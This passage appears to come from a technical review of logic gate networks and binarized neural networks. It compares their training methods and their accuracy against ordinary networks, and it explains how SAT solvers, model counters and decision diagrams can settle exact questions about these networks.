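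Another approach is to harden parts of the network before training ends. In *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) harden the convolutional layers one at a time, starting nearest the input, each as soon as its probabilities stop changing much. The later layers then train on actual bits and can adapt to them. Hardening more layers narrowed the gap, but hardening all of them early did not give the best final accuracy, probably because it left too little room for further learning.

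Gerlach compared several such schedules. The simplest, which fixes all the gates at once partway through training, did about as well as one that fixes them unit by unit. The simplest schedule also beat CAGE on every network tested, by up to three percentage points, even though CAGE is designed to nearly eliminate the selection gap. Giving the rest of the network time to adapt to hard gates seems to matter more than the order in which the gates harden.

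### Gate trees for images

Random wiring is as likely to pair pixels from opposite corners of an image as neighboring ones, which is wasteful because most visual patterns are local. The early networks also worked well only up to about six layers. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems.

In their networks, the filter that slides across the image is a small tree of gates. A tree with two levels computes

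output = f₃(f₁(a₁, a₂), f₂(a₃, a₄))

where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are gates that training chooses. Most of their trees have three levels, with eight inputs and seven gates. The program picks the inputs at random from a small window, usually 3 × 3 positions, and applies the same tree at every position in the image.

A chip that processes the whole image at once needs a separate copy of the tree for each position, which means 32 × 32 = 1,024 copies in the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network. This repetition should help an analyst, who has to work out what a tree does only once. It is also more regular than the chance overlaps between neurons in a binarized layer.

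After each layer of trees, an OR gate pools every 2 × 2 block of outputs, giving 1 if the tree's pattern occurs anywhere in the block. Training uses the largest of the four values in place of the OR because this takes less computation than the probability formula. Training also offset the tendency of repeated ORs to push wires toward 1. The average value after pooling was 66.5% at the start, compared with 50% in a network without pooling, but training soon lowered the values going into the ORs until the average coming out returned to the level without pooling.

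Deep networks are hard to train because of their random starting values. A unit that gives all sixteen gates equal probability outputs 0.5 whatever its inputs are, because every formula f is balanced by its opposite, 1 − f. Random starting values put most units close to this state. The signal then moves closer to 0.5 with each layer, and during backpropagation each gate shrinks the gradient to between a tenth and a fifth of its size, so less than a ten-thousandth of it remains after six layers.

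Petersen's team therefore start each unit with a probability of about 90% on "copy A". The untrained network mostly passes its inputs along, and training replaces copies with other gates where they are useful. Any copies that remain need no gates in hardware, since a copy is just a wire. This change let the team train networks with fifteen layers of adjustable gates. Removing it lowered the accuracy of one of their larger networks by almost nine percentage points.

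Their larger CIFAR-10 networks also use hand-designed detectors for edges and curves to produce the first bits. The team translate these detectors into gates and include them in their gate counts. Wang and colleagues still leave these networks out of their comparisons, arguing that the detectors use floating-point arithmetic, so the models are not Boolean. The detectors are a rare case of components whose meaning an analyst knows, but only because people designed them.

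### Four numbers instead of sixteen

Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, trace both the fading gradients and much of the discretization gap to the sixteen numbers at each unit. Since each gate has an opposite, their contributions to the gradient largely cancel. The numbers also overlap in meaning, so the most probable gate is not always the one closest to what the unit does. In their example, a unit has probability 0.4 on "copy A", 0.3 on "copy B" and 0.3 on OR:

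| A | B | Mixture | Copy A | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hardening would choose "copy A", even though the mixture behaves more like OR.

Their alternative is to give each unit four numbers, one for each row of its truth table. Each number, r, is the probability that the output is 1 in that row:

output = (1 − a)(1 − b)r₀₀ + (1 − a)b r₀₁ + a(1 − b)r₁₀ + ab r₁₁

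This form can represent any mixture of the sixteen formulas. The earlier unit, with 0.6 on AND and 0.4 on OR, has the rows 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 1. For inputs of 0.9 and 0.2, the new formula again gives 0.476. Hardening now rounds each row separately, which turns that unit into AND and the unit in the table into OR.

Using four numbers per gate instead of sixteen cuts the number of parameters to a quarter. In a very deep network, the new method reached the old method's best accuracy in 26,000 training steps instead of 222,000. In a convolutional network five times as deep as usual, the hardened circuit was more than 1.3 times as accurate as with sixteen numbers, mainly because the discretization gap was much smaller. The pass-through start is still needed, because with ordinary random starting values the gradients faded almost to nothing over 40 layers. Hedging is also still possible, since a row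 at 0.55 rounds to 1 just like a row at 0.99.

### Learning the wiring

In a randomly wired network, the program chooses each gate's inputs before training, so which wires meet at a gate is unrelated to the task. Training can bypass a connection by choosing a gate that ignores one input, but it can't add a new one. This matters for reverse engineering because chip analysts group gates by their connections, relying on these to reflect a design.

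Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2025), in *A Method for Optimizing Connections in Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, learn the wiring as well as the gates. Each gate input starts as a softmax-weighted mixture of candidate wires, typically 8 or 16. The softmax temperature falls during training until one wire has nearly all the weight, and then the choice of gate sharpens in the same way. The benefit was greatest in shallow networks. When every wire in the previous layer was a candidate, accuracy improved only in networks of one or two layers.

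Considering every wire also takes an enormous amount of memory. Wang and colleagues estimate that a single layer of a medium-sized convolutional network could need more than 3,400 GB. They avoid this by changing what the sixteen numbers at a unit stand for. Each number belongs to a candidate that consists of a gate and its own pair of input wires, so a unit can try up to 32 wires at a time. Once the probabilities at a unit stop changing, the program does one of three things:

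- If one candidate has a probability of at least 95%, it keeps that candidate and replaces the other fifteen with random new ones.
- If no candidate has more than 40%, it replaces all sixteen.
- Otherwise, it leaves the unit alone to continue learning.

By the end of training, often more than 90% of the units have one clearly dominant candidate. Wang's team also found that learned wiring makes gate trees unnecessary. A single gate works as a filter when training selects its two inputs from the window, and the team's networks of these filters were more accurate than tree-based networks with more gates.

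A wire in one of these networks is at least weak evidence about the task, because it did better than a number of random alternatives. It may not be the best possible wire, since the program tries only a small sample.

### Binarized neurons, gates and lookup tables

A binarized neuron always compares a count with a threshold, whereas in a logic gate network training determines the logic itself. Petersen and colleagues estimate that a binarized neuron needs about eight gates per input, one to multiply by the weight and seven to count. That is probably too high for a finished network, which no longer needs the multiplication and can count with about five gates per input using a parallel counter. Even so, a binarized neuron with 1,000 inputs needs thousands of gates, while a unit in a logic gate network is a single gate.

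Networks of lookup tables lie between the two. A lookup table is a truth table stored in memory, and those in modern programmable chips typically have six inputs. A six-input table has 2⁶ = 64 rows, so it can represent 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) different functions. A softmax with one number per function is infeasible at that size, but the row-by-row method of Rüttgers and colleagues would need only 64 numbers.

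LogicNets, an earlier system from 2020, derives its tables from a sparse network of low-precision neurons. Each neuron has so few input bits that a program can list its output for every combination. Rüttgers and colleagues object that this leaves much of what a table can compute unused. The neuron behind the table is still based on a weighted sum, and a single weighted sum with a threshold can't even compute XOR.

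Differentiable weightless networks, introduced in 2024, extend the logic gate approach to units with more than two inputs. According to Gerlach, they use discrete values in the forward pass and approximate the gradients. They also learn their wiring, but they do so using the large weight matrices that Wang's team set out to avoid.

Larger tables give an analyst fewer units to examine, but each unit takes more work. All sixteen two-input gates have familiar names or short descriptions. A six-input table still fits on one page, but most six-input functions have no description much shorter than the table.

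## Accuracy, size and training cost compared with ordinary networks

Logic gate networks come close to ordinary networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) but fall well short on color photographs (CIFAR-10), and they usually take longer to train. Most of the evidence comes from these two datasets, which nearly every study uses.

### Digits and small photographs

In 2022, Petersen and colleagues reached 98.47% accuracy on MNIST with 384,000 gates. Their largest CIFAR-10 network had 5.12 million gates and reached 62.14% after 90.3 hours of training, while their small baseline, an ordinary neural network, reached 50.79% after 0.8 hours. Their 2024 convolutional networks reached 86.29% on CIFAR-10 with 61 million gates, and a smaller version, also from 2024, reached 85% with fewer than 29 million. Rüttgers and colleagues attribute the low gate count partly to starting training with gates that pass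 an input through unchanged.

Much of the work since then has gone into smaller circuits. With learned wiring, Mommen and colleagues reached 98.19% on MNIST with 8,000 gates and 98.68% with 16,000. Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis (2025), in *LILogic Net*, reached 98.45% with 8,000 gates. (Their introduction gives 98.95% for that size, but their results table shows that this took 32,000.)

Ordinary convolutional networks reach about 99.8% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Keller Jordan (2024) trained one to 94% in 3.29 seconds on a single GPU.

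| Network | Data | Accuracy | Gates | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen, 2022 | MNIST | 98.47% | 384,000 | – |
| Petersen, 2024 | MNIST | 99.35% | 1.27 million | – |
| Fojcik | MNIST | 98.45% | 8,000 | 4.3 minutes |
| Fojcik | MNIST | 98.95% | 32,000 | 57 minutes |
| Petersen, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | 62.14% | 5.12 million | 90.3 hours |
| Fojcik | CIFAR-10 | 60.98% | 256,000 | 1.8 hours |
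| Petersen, 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 86.29% | 61 million | – |
| Jordan (ordinary) | CIFAR-10 | 94% | – | 3.29 seconds |

The training times come from different GPUs, so only the large differences mean much. Binarized networks classify photographs more accurately than logic gate networks. One that Courbariaux and colleagues trained in 2016 reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Fojcik's team also trained on randomly rotated and stretched copies of the digits, but the 2022 team did not. The extra data explains only part of the improvement, because a single layer of 8,000 gates trained on the same data reached 91.48% accuracy with random wiring, seven points less than with learned wiring.

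The 8,000-gate circuit has only one layer. Each gate reads two pixels, and its output counts directly toward one digit, with 800 gates per digit. The circuit's accuracy comes from choosing good pairs of pixels and adding up a lot of weak evidence, which is closer to an ordinary weighted sum than one might expect of a logic circuit. An analyst could easily read any single gate but would still have to make sense of a sum of 800 terms for each digit.

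The vote also takes up most of the hardware, although the gate counts leave it out. On a programmable chip, the 8,000 gates use only 3,491 of the circuit's 14,076 lookup tables. With fewer output gates, the vote needs smaller counters. In *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026), a follow-up by Mommen's group, one layer of 1,000 gates with learned wiring reached 92.83% accuracy, compared with 91.16% for a layer of 8,000 randomly wired gates. The smaller layer needed 7-bit counters instead of 10-bit ones.

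### More classes

With ten classes, a network can give each class thousands of output bits. In *From MNIST to ImageNet*, Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested whether the class vote still works with many more classes. Their standard network had six layers of 64,000 randomly wired gates each, and a larger one had 256,000 per layer. For comparison, they trained ordinary fully connected networks with three hidden layers.

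The first test used artificial images of 784 bits, designed so that only the output stage should be difficult. Each class had between 5 and 40 fixed bits, and the rest were random. The ordinary network's accuracy stayed above 86% up to 100 classes and fell to about 50% at 1,000 to 2,000. The larger logic gate network was still more accurate at 2,000 classes, with only 32 output bits per class. Changing the standard logic gate network's total number of outputs from 16,000 to 256,000 had little effect. Voting therefore works with many classes, as long as the earlier layers supply useful bits.

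A logic-gate network needs tuning because the best value for the constant that divides each class's count in training depends on how many output bits each class has. Brändle's team combined several datasets of digits, letters, Japanese characters and clothing into one with 67 classes. The logic-gate network's accuracy was 56.78% with a constant of 1, 83.42% with 10 and 62.12% with 100, compared with 83.53% for the ordinary network.

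Results were weaker on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The team shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels, because training on larger ones would have taken too long, and gave the network 256,000 gates per layer. With a constant of 100, its accuracy came close to the ordinary network's for up to 100 classes. Beyond that, no setting they tried could match the ordinary network, and doubling each layer to 512,000 gates did not improve accuracy significantly. The ordinary network was also a weak baseline, with three layers of 512 units and no convolution.

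Brändle's team suspect that the fan-in cones are too small. In a six-layer network, each output bit depends on at most 0.7% of a photograph's input bits, compared with 8% for the artificial images. Cone size can't be the whole explanation, because one of Fojcik's single-layer networks reached 55.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 8,000 gates, even though each of its output bits depends on just two input bits. The best six-layer network with a class vote in Brändle's study reached 54.72% with 384,000 gates. The comparison is rough because Fojcik's team used finer brightness thresholds and extra training images. Still, which bits a gate reads seems to matter at least as much as how many bits reach the output.

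### More layers

Adding layers makes the cones larger, but in a randomly wired network it doesn't help. An, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, trained networks of up to 150 layers with the pass-through start and single gates during training, which largely prevent the gradients from fading. They compared random wiring with a layout of their own on CIFAR-10, using 12,000 gates per layer:

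| Layers | Random wiring | An's layout |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.56% | 53.59% |
| 50 | 50.16% | 56.12% |
| 150 | 47.91% | 56.50% |

An's team blame the wiring, because an early gate in a deep random network feeds nearly every output bit, and the training signals returning from those outputs are too weak to use or cancel each other. The team measured this before training began, so it is indirect evidence about what happens during training.

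Their layout gives each output bit its own chain of gates. Every gate takes the result of the previous gate in its chain and one bit of the original image, which training selects from 32 random candidates. The chains are more accurate than randomly connected networks, even though a four-layer chain can use only five image bits and an output of a four-layer random network can depend on 16.

In a trained 100-layer network, 88.4% of the gates just pass the chain's bit along and 11.4% combine it with an image bit. An average output therefore depends on only about a dozen image bits, which makes its cone very easy for a chip analyst to trace. But with 128,000 gates per layer, going from 4 layers to 80 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 57.31% to 59.61%, while using twenty times the nominal number of gates. An and colleagues don't claim that their layout is best for a fixed number of gates.

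Rüttgers's team also found that adding depth eventually stopped helping on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. They too suspect that random wiring is the cause. Finer brightness thresholds improved an ordinary convolutional network but not a convolutional logic gate network, which suggests that randomly placed wires can't use the extra detail.

Learning the wiring is the obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of memory. If each of the two inputs to every gate in a layer of 128,000 gates can connect to any of 128,000 wires, training has to store 2 × 128,000² numbers, about 33 billion. Fojcik's team also tried limiting each input to 32 random candidates, which would reduce the total for this layer to about 8 million.

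Restricting the choice of wires can improve accuracy in deeper networks. On MNIST, with 2,000 gates per layer, increasing the depth from one layer to four lowered accuracy from 97.25% to 92.00% when the choice was free, but raised it from 96.38% to 97.71% when the choice was limited to 32 candidates.

### Redundant kernels

Convolutional logic gate networks can also be made wider by adding kernels, the small gate trees that slide across the image. In *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (October 2026), Park, Lee and colleagues increased the first layer's kernels from 128 to 512 and widened the later layers in proportion, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 leveled off.

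To find out why, they compared the kernels within each layer. All the kernels have the same tree shape with seven gates, so the team could line up the gates of any two kernels and count the truth-table rows in which they differ. XOR and OR, for example, differ in one row, and XOR and AND in three. Two kernels made of random gates would differ in 14 rows on average. The trained kernels were much more alike, and became more so as the network grew:

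| Kernels in the first layer | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, in rows | 3.05 | 2.50 | 2.05 | 1.86 |

This measure compares only gates, so two kernels with the same gates but different input wires count as identical, even though they respond to different patterns. Kernels would also look alike if many gates were still the copy gates they started as. The choice of gates is clearly repetitive, but some of the extra kernels may be more useful than the measure suggests.

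To remedy this, Park divides the kernels into groups and adds a router, a small logic circuit that picks one group for each image by counting bits. In a version that needs fewer resources, the router chooses only among the first level of gates, where the kernels had been most alike. Routing whole kernels raised the average difference from 2.05 to 4.78 at a width of 384. The effect on accuracy was smaller. At a width of 576, the first-level version raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 68.56% to 70.28%. A router with random, untrained gates reached 69.35%, so nearly half of the gain did not depend on learning which group to pick.

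On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 photographs, accuracy rose from 10.55% to 13.35%, while ordinary convolutional networks exceed 60%. Park and colleagues also report 62.46% on CIFAR-100. That figure is hard to reconcile with other work, since the best convolutional logic gate network in Brändle's study reached 30.96%.

Park found the leveling off in one architecture over a narrow range of widths, so it doesn't establish a ceiling for the whole family. The accuracy of Petersen's 2024 networks rose from 60.38% with 400,000 gates to 86.29% with 61 million, though the larger networks also had finer inputs and hand-designed edge detectors.

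None of these teams trained a logic gate network on full-size ImageNet photographs, so nobody knows how well one would do. Networks with billions of gates are also untested, as is learned wiring in a network as large as the 2024 record holder. Park and colleagues describe the scale of large language models as a remaining challenge. The recorded failures mostly involve random wiring, so they provide little evidence about what a large network with better wiring could do.

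### Binarized networks on ImageNet

Binarized networks have gone much further. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020) reached 69.4% accuracy on full-size ImageNet with ReActNet, within three points of the same network without binarization. Guo, Bethge and colleagues (2022) reached 80.57% with BNext, the first binarized network to pass 80%. The best ordinary networks passed 90% in 2021.

These networks are only partly binary. In ReActNet, the first and last layers use real numbers. Each binary convolution in between has a shortcut that carries real numbers past it and adds them to its output. Learned real-valued shifts and slopes then adjust the result. The next convolution reduces its inputs to +1 and −1, but the unreduced numbers continue along the next shortcut.

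The folding trick from the section on Boolean formulas doesn't work here, because the result of a count must be kept as a number instead of being reduced to a single bit. An engineer could still write the network as a circuit, but it would need arithmetic on multi-bit numbers throughout. The ImageNet figures measure the accuracy of networks that combine binary convolutions with real-valued components, not of a network made entirely of voting neurons.

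### Why "one-bit" language models are different

The best-known design for "one-bit" language models is BitNet b1.58, which Ma, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024. The weights in its main layers are ternary rather than binary, so each is −1, 0 or +1. The name comes from log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58, the number of bits needed to store a choice among three values.

The activations, however, keep eight bits. A unit in BitNet adds and subtracts numbers with up to 256 levels, whereas a binarized neuron adds only +1s and −1s. Even with two eight-bit inputs, a unit would have a truth table of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rows, compared with four for two binary inputs. The attention layers, which let the model relate words to each other, also multiply activations by activations, and ternary weights don't simplify that step. "One-bit" refers to how compactly the weights can be stored, but an analyst would still have to follow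 signals with many possible values.

Making the activations binary as well is much harder. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to do this with BERT, an older language model often used to classify text. With one standard method, fully binarized BERT did no better on several tasks than always guessing the most common class. Specialized training methods recover the accuracy, but the resulting networks still depend on arithmetic.

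### Recurrent and attention networks made of gates

Little work exists on logic gate networks for sequences. Bührer and colleagues (2025) built a recurrent version, which reads a sentence step by step and carries a state from each step to the next. They tested it on English–German translation and measured BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. The soft network scored 5.00, the hardened circuit 4.39, and an ordinary recurrent network 5.41.

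Rüttgers and colleagues cite this work as matching ordinary networks with 20,000 times fewer logic operations. However, all these scores are very low. The original transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, scored 28.4 on the same benchmark in 2017. The experiment shows that a recurrent circuit can be trained, but not whether it can translate well.

Results for attention are even scarcer. Li and colleagues mention a Boolean attention network that Shi and colleagues (2025) trained from scratch, but give no accuracy for it. They also mention LL-ViT, an image model that uses learned lookup tables in some layers and ordinary arithmetic for attention. Li and colleagues themselves convert a trained transformer, which is a different problem from training one from scratch.

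### Learning from an ordinary network

If ordinary networks are easier to train, they might serve as teachers. In distillation, a "student" network learns to match both the correct labels and a teacher's output probabilities. The probabilities contain information that the labels don't, for example that a handwritten "e" looks a little like a "c".

Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, published in November 2026, applied this to logic gate networks that learn their wiring and input thresholds too. They used 20 sets of tabular data, many of them medical, and no images. They tried four versions of the method, which differ in how they search for settings and in whether the teacher guides the choice of gates, the wiring or both. These are some of the results, as accuracy averaged over the classes:

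| Data | Teacher | Logic network alone | Best distilled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 79.30% | 59.38% | 74.93% |
| Heart | 83.80% | 79.71% | 86.62% |
| Letter | 97.00% | 72.63% | 75.46% |
| Stroke | 94.90% | 77.28% | 75.42% |

The largest gain was 15.55 points, on the liver data. The student was more accurate than its teacher on the heart data but remained more than 20 points behind it on the letter data. The distilled circuits stayed small. The best one for letters needs about 28,000 gate operations, compared with 12.4 million for the teacher.

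Averaged over all 20 sets, no single distilled version raised accuracy by more than one point over the undistilled network, and the version that guided only the choice of gates lowered it by about half a point. The best distilled version for each set beat the undistilled network on 17 of the 20, but this overstates the benefit because the best version varied between sets and was chosen by its accuracy on the test data.

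Distillation may do more to shorten training. On a larger set of census records, finding good settings for a logic gate network and training it took about 13 hours and gave 82.64% accuracy. With a teacher model, Suh and Jha skipped the search, picked a large layout arbitrarily and reached 82.60% in about 3 hours. The teacher took about five minutes to train and was 85.50% accurate.

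## Which exact questions can be answered about a binary network

Logic gate networks and fully binarized networks are less accurate than ordinary ones, but an analyst can settle questions about them for every possible input. The simplest question is whether any input makes the network do a certain thing, and a SAT solver can answer it. Counting those inputs takes a different program, a model counter. An analyst with many questions about the same network can also try to compile its whole function into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that gives many answers quickly.

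### How a solver proves that no input exists

To prove that a network always has some property, the analyst adds the negation of the property to the network's formula, as in the earlier search for altered images. If the combined formula is unsatisfiable, meaning it has no solution, the property always holds.

Yang and colleagues give an example small enough to follow by hand. A neuron outputs 1 when at least two of x₁, NOT x₂ and x₃ are true. In effect, the question is whether it can output 0 for an input that meets three conditions:

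- x₁ OR NOT x₂
- NOT x₁ OR x₃
- an odd number of the inputs are 1

The solver proceeds like this:

1. It tries x₃ = 1. The output is 0, so at most one of the neuron's literals can be true, and x₃ already is. That forces x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.
2. These values violate the condition "x₁ OR NOT x₂", so the solver records that x₃ must be 0.
3. With x₃ = 0, "NOT x₁ OR x₃" forces x₁ = 0, and then "x₁ OR NOT x₂" forces x₂ = 0.
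4. Now no input is 1, but the number of ones has to be odd. Nothing is left to try, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

The neuron therefore outputs 1 whenever the conditions hold. Jia and Rinard describe the same operations in general terms as branching (trying a value), propagation (working out what follows) and clause learning (recording why an attempt failed). Here the recorded fact, x₃ = 0, rules out half of all inputs. Facts like this let a solver cover all 2⁷⁸⁴ black-and-white digit images without trying each one.

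### Why an exact question can still be hard

The clause (x₁ OR NOT x₂ OR x₃) can be written as a binarized neuron with weights +, −, + and a popcount threshold of 1. A formula with m such clauses becomes a layer of m neurons, each connected to three inputs. A final neuron with threshold m outputs 1 only if every clause holds. Asking whether this network ever outputs 1 is the same as asking whether the formula has a solution.

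That problem, 3-SAT, is a standard NP-complete problem. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Cheng and colleagues used nearly the same construction to prove that verifying binarized networks is NP-complete. The argument also applies to logic gate networks, because two gates can compute a three-literal clause and a tree of AND gates can join the clauses.

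Continuous networks are no better off. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) builds 3-SAT formulas into ordinary networks whose units replace negative numbers with zero, an operation known as ReLU. The trick is to force a continuous input to be binary. For x between 0 and 1, the equation

x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0

holds only at x = 0 and x = 1. The organizers of *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included 100 networks of this type, made from random formulas with up to 100 variables. Because they knew the right answers in advance, they could use these networks to catch bugs in the competing programs.

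The proof shows that some binarized networks are as hard to analyze as any 3-SAT formula. It doesn't show that training produces such networks, and it says nothing about how hard a particular question is. Cheng's team asked whether any image could give two digits a high score at once. Their network had three hidden layers of 100 neurons, and these are the times with shared counts:

| Score required for both digits | Does such an image exist? | Solving time |
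|---|---|---|
| 18% of the maximum | Yes | 54 seconds |
| 30% | Yes | 57 seconds |
| 60% | Yes | 10 minutes 50 seconds |
| 90% | No | 1 minute |

Every row uses the same network, but one question took more than ten times as long as the others. Without shared counts, it exceeded the 90-minute limit. On a larger network for traffic signs, neither version could answer the 60% question. Cheng and colleagues suspect that 60% is near the point where the answer changes from yes to no. When the required score is low, many suitable images probably exist, and when it is very high, contradictions appear early.

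### Solving times, and how training changes them

Early solvers could handle small networks that classify digits. Narodytska and colleagues took 200 correctly classified test images from each of three data sets and used a solver to check whether small changes could make their 500-neuron network misclassify them. With a limit of 300 seconds per image, the solver settled 180 of the 200 cases on plain digits when each pixel could change by one brightness level out of 256.

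The most telling results come from digits with patches of photographs behind them:

| Allowed change per pixel | Proved safe | Misclassified after a change | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 138 | 53 | 9 |
| 3 levels | 20 | 87 | 93 |
| 5 levels | 3 | 101 | 96 |

A change of one level is invisible, but it was enough to make the network misclassify at least 53 images. One likely reason is that this network reduces each pixel to a single bit, so a tiny change can flip any pixel right at the cutoff.

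By 2020, Jia and Rinard had made solving far faster, partly with their solver's built-in support for counting, which sped it up by a factor of more than a hundred. Changing how they trained the networks made an even greater difference. One change concerned where the zero weights go. An older method set 81% of the weights in a small convolutional network to zero, but only 16% of those in the first layer. Their own method set 84% to zero overall and 91% in the first layer. The other change was the penalty on high thresholds described earlier. The table gives average solving times for 40 images:

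| Network and data | Change in training | Solving time before | Solving time after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, MNIST | Zeros spread evenly | 756 s | 0.002 s | 97.59% | 97.35% |
| Large, MNIST | Threshold penalty | 2,443 s | 0.005 s | 98.88% | 96.26% |
| Large, CIFAR-10 | Threshold penalty | 206 s | 0.009 s | 53.91% | 35.17% |

The "before" times are underestimates, because the solver timed out on some images after an hour. Networks with the same layout can differ in solving time by a factor of several hundred thousand, so the worst case is a poor predictor of the time any one network will take. Spreading the zeros evenly barely reduced accuracy on digits, whereas the penalty reduced it by nearly 19 percentage points on photographs. Greater robustness partly offset that loss, since accuracy under a standard attack rose from 15% to 25%.

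Jia and Rinard also compared their networks with real-valued ones of the same layout, which another group had trained to be easy to verify. The binary networks were 338 to 2,441 times faster to verify. For the large CIFAR-10 network and the larger of two allowed changes to the input, verification took 0.18 seconds per image instead of 422. The solver proved 22.55% of the images correctly classified and safe, compared with 19.8% for the real-valued network. For the smaller change, the real-valued network did better, with 41.4% against 30.49%. But the proofs for real-valued networks ignore rounding errors, and in earlier work Jia and Rinard had found inputs that fooled networks after a verifier had ruled such inputs out.

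Networks without such special training can still be hard to verify. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) trained nine dense digit networks by the standard method and looked for the largest change they could prove harmless within an hour per attempt. They measured the total change over all pixels, so turning one black pixel fully white counts as 1. For the smallest network, with two layers of 100 neurons, all five methods reached the same average, 7.23, which suggests that the limit came from the network rather than the methods. For the largest, with layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons, the simplest method reached 0.64 and the best 3.88. The time limit clearly mattered there, and even the best result covers a total change of less than four full pixels out of 784.

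### Checking the proof itself

When a solver finds an input, anyone can check it by running the network on it. This check isn't possible when the solver reports "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such input exists, so a bug in the solver could produce a false proof. Yang and colleagues therefore have their solver record every step, and a separate program checks the steps. They proved mathematically that this checker is correct, down to its machine code.

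During development, the checker exposed a bug in the solver that would have been hard to catch with ordinary testing. In some cases the solver replaced a neuron's literals with their opposites but kept tracking the old ones, so it derived wrong conclusions about the neuron.

Their benchmark has 960 questions about whether changing a few input bits can alter a binarized network's output. The solver proved that it can't in all 125 cases where that is true, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs within 500 seconds. A leading solver that works only with clauses proved 77. Yang's team still describe the networks that earlier exact methods could handle as "toy-sized", with hundreds of neurons and a few layers.

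### Counting the inputs

In the other 835 cases, at least one harmful change exists. An analyst would then want to know whether it is a rare accident or one of billions. Listing the solutions is usually hopeless, but Yang and colleagues can estimate their number by adding random conditions. Each condition requires an odd (or even) number of ones among a random set of variables, which removes about half of the solutions. After enough conditions, few enough remain to list. If m conditions leave n solutions, the estimate is

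number of solutions ≈ n × 2ᵐ

For example, if 40 solutions remain after 30 conditions, the estimated total is about 43 billion. With the settings in Yang's tests, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true number.

Counting also requires "unsatisfiable" proofs, because the solver has to prove that its final list is complete. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, Yang's team got checked counts for 827 of the 960 questions. The same approach with neurons written as clauses produced only 41, largely because each listed solution then includes values for a huge number of auxiliary variables.

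### Compiling the whole function

A decision diagram tests the inputs one after another and leads to an output. Here is one for the neuron from the first example, which needs two of x₁, NOT x₂ and x₃ to be true:

```
start: x1 = 1 -> A           x1 = 0 -> B
A:     x2 = 0 -> output 1    x2 = 1 -> C
B:     x2 = 0 -> C           x2 = 1 -> output 0
C:     x3 = 1 -> output 1    x3 = 0 -> output 0
```

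Two paths lead to C because exactly one literal is true on each, and only that count affects the output from there on. Merging paths keeps the diagram small and makes it easy to count the assignments that give 1, working from the bottom up. From C, one of the two remaining assignments gives 1. The count is three of four from A, one of four from B, and four of eight from the start.

A single binarized neuron always has a manageable diagram, whose size grows at most with the square of the number of inputs. Combining the diagrams of many neurons is harder, because each combination can multiply their sizes. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) combined them for small image networks using sentential decision diagrams, a more general and often much smaller form. Each network distinguished between two digits in black-and-white images of 16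 × 16 pixels. The weights were real numbers, but all inputs and activations were binary, so each network was a Boolean function.

Shi's team converted a network that distinguished the digits 0 and 1 with 98.74% accuracy into a diagram of 5,900 nodes. The diagram let them find the smallest set of pixels that determines the network's output for a given image. For one image of a 0, the set was three white pixels. As long as those three stay white, the network classifies the image as a 0, whatever the other 253 pixels are. The team filled in the other pixels to look like a 1, and the network still classified the image as a 0. They conclude that the network had found pixels that separate the training images well, without learning the conceptual difference between the digits.

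The diagram also showed that a block of pixels near the middle of the image never affects the answer. Only one filter in the second layer uses these pixels, and the output does not depend on that filter. This would be hard to find from the weights alone, because the filter is connected like any other.

The team took two networks that distinguish 1 from 2 and calculated how many pixels must flip to change each network's answer, on average over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images. The averages were 11.77 and 3.62, although the networks' accuracies were close, at 98.18% and 96.93%. Nearly all of those images are random noise, and on real test images the averages were much closer, at 4.47 and 2.61. An exact average over every possible image may therefore be a poor guide to how many flipped pixels a network can tolerate on real images.

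Truth-table networks keep every block small from the start, so no large function has to be compiled afterwards. In *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (2023), each block works like an image filter but reads so few bits that a program can list its complete truth table. The tables yield a set of rules exactly equivalent to the network. A further step reduces the number of rules but may also reduce accuracy, so the shortest version may not match the network exactly. Benamira and colleagues (2024) verified networks of this family with a solver, but according to Kresse and colleagues, the verification tested robustness only around individual inputs.

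### Fairness proofs for logic gate networks

Kresse and colleagues went further and tried to prove properties that hold everywhere. Their fairness condition compares two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity or gender:

for all such pairs x and x′: if confidence(x) > κ, then class(x) = class(x′)

The confidence is the winning class's share of all the output bits that equal 1. If 90 of these bits count toward high income and 60 toward low income, the confidence is 0.6.

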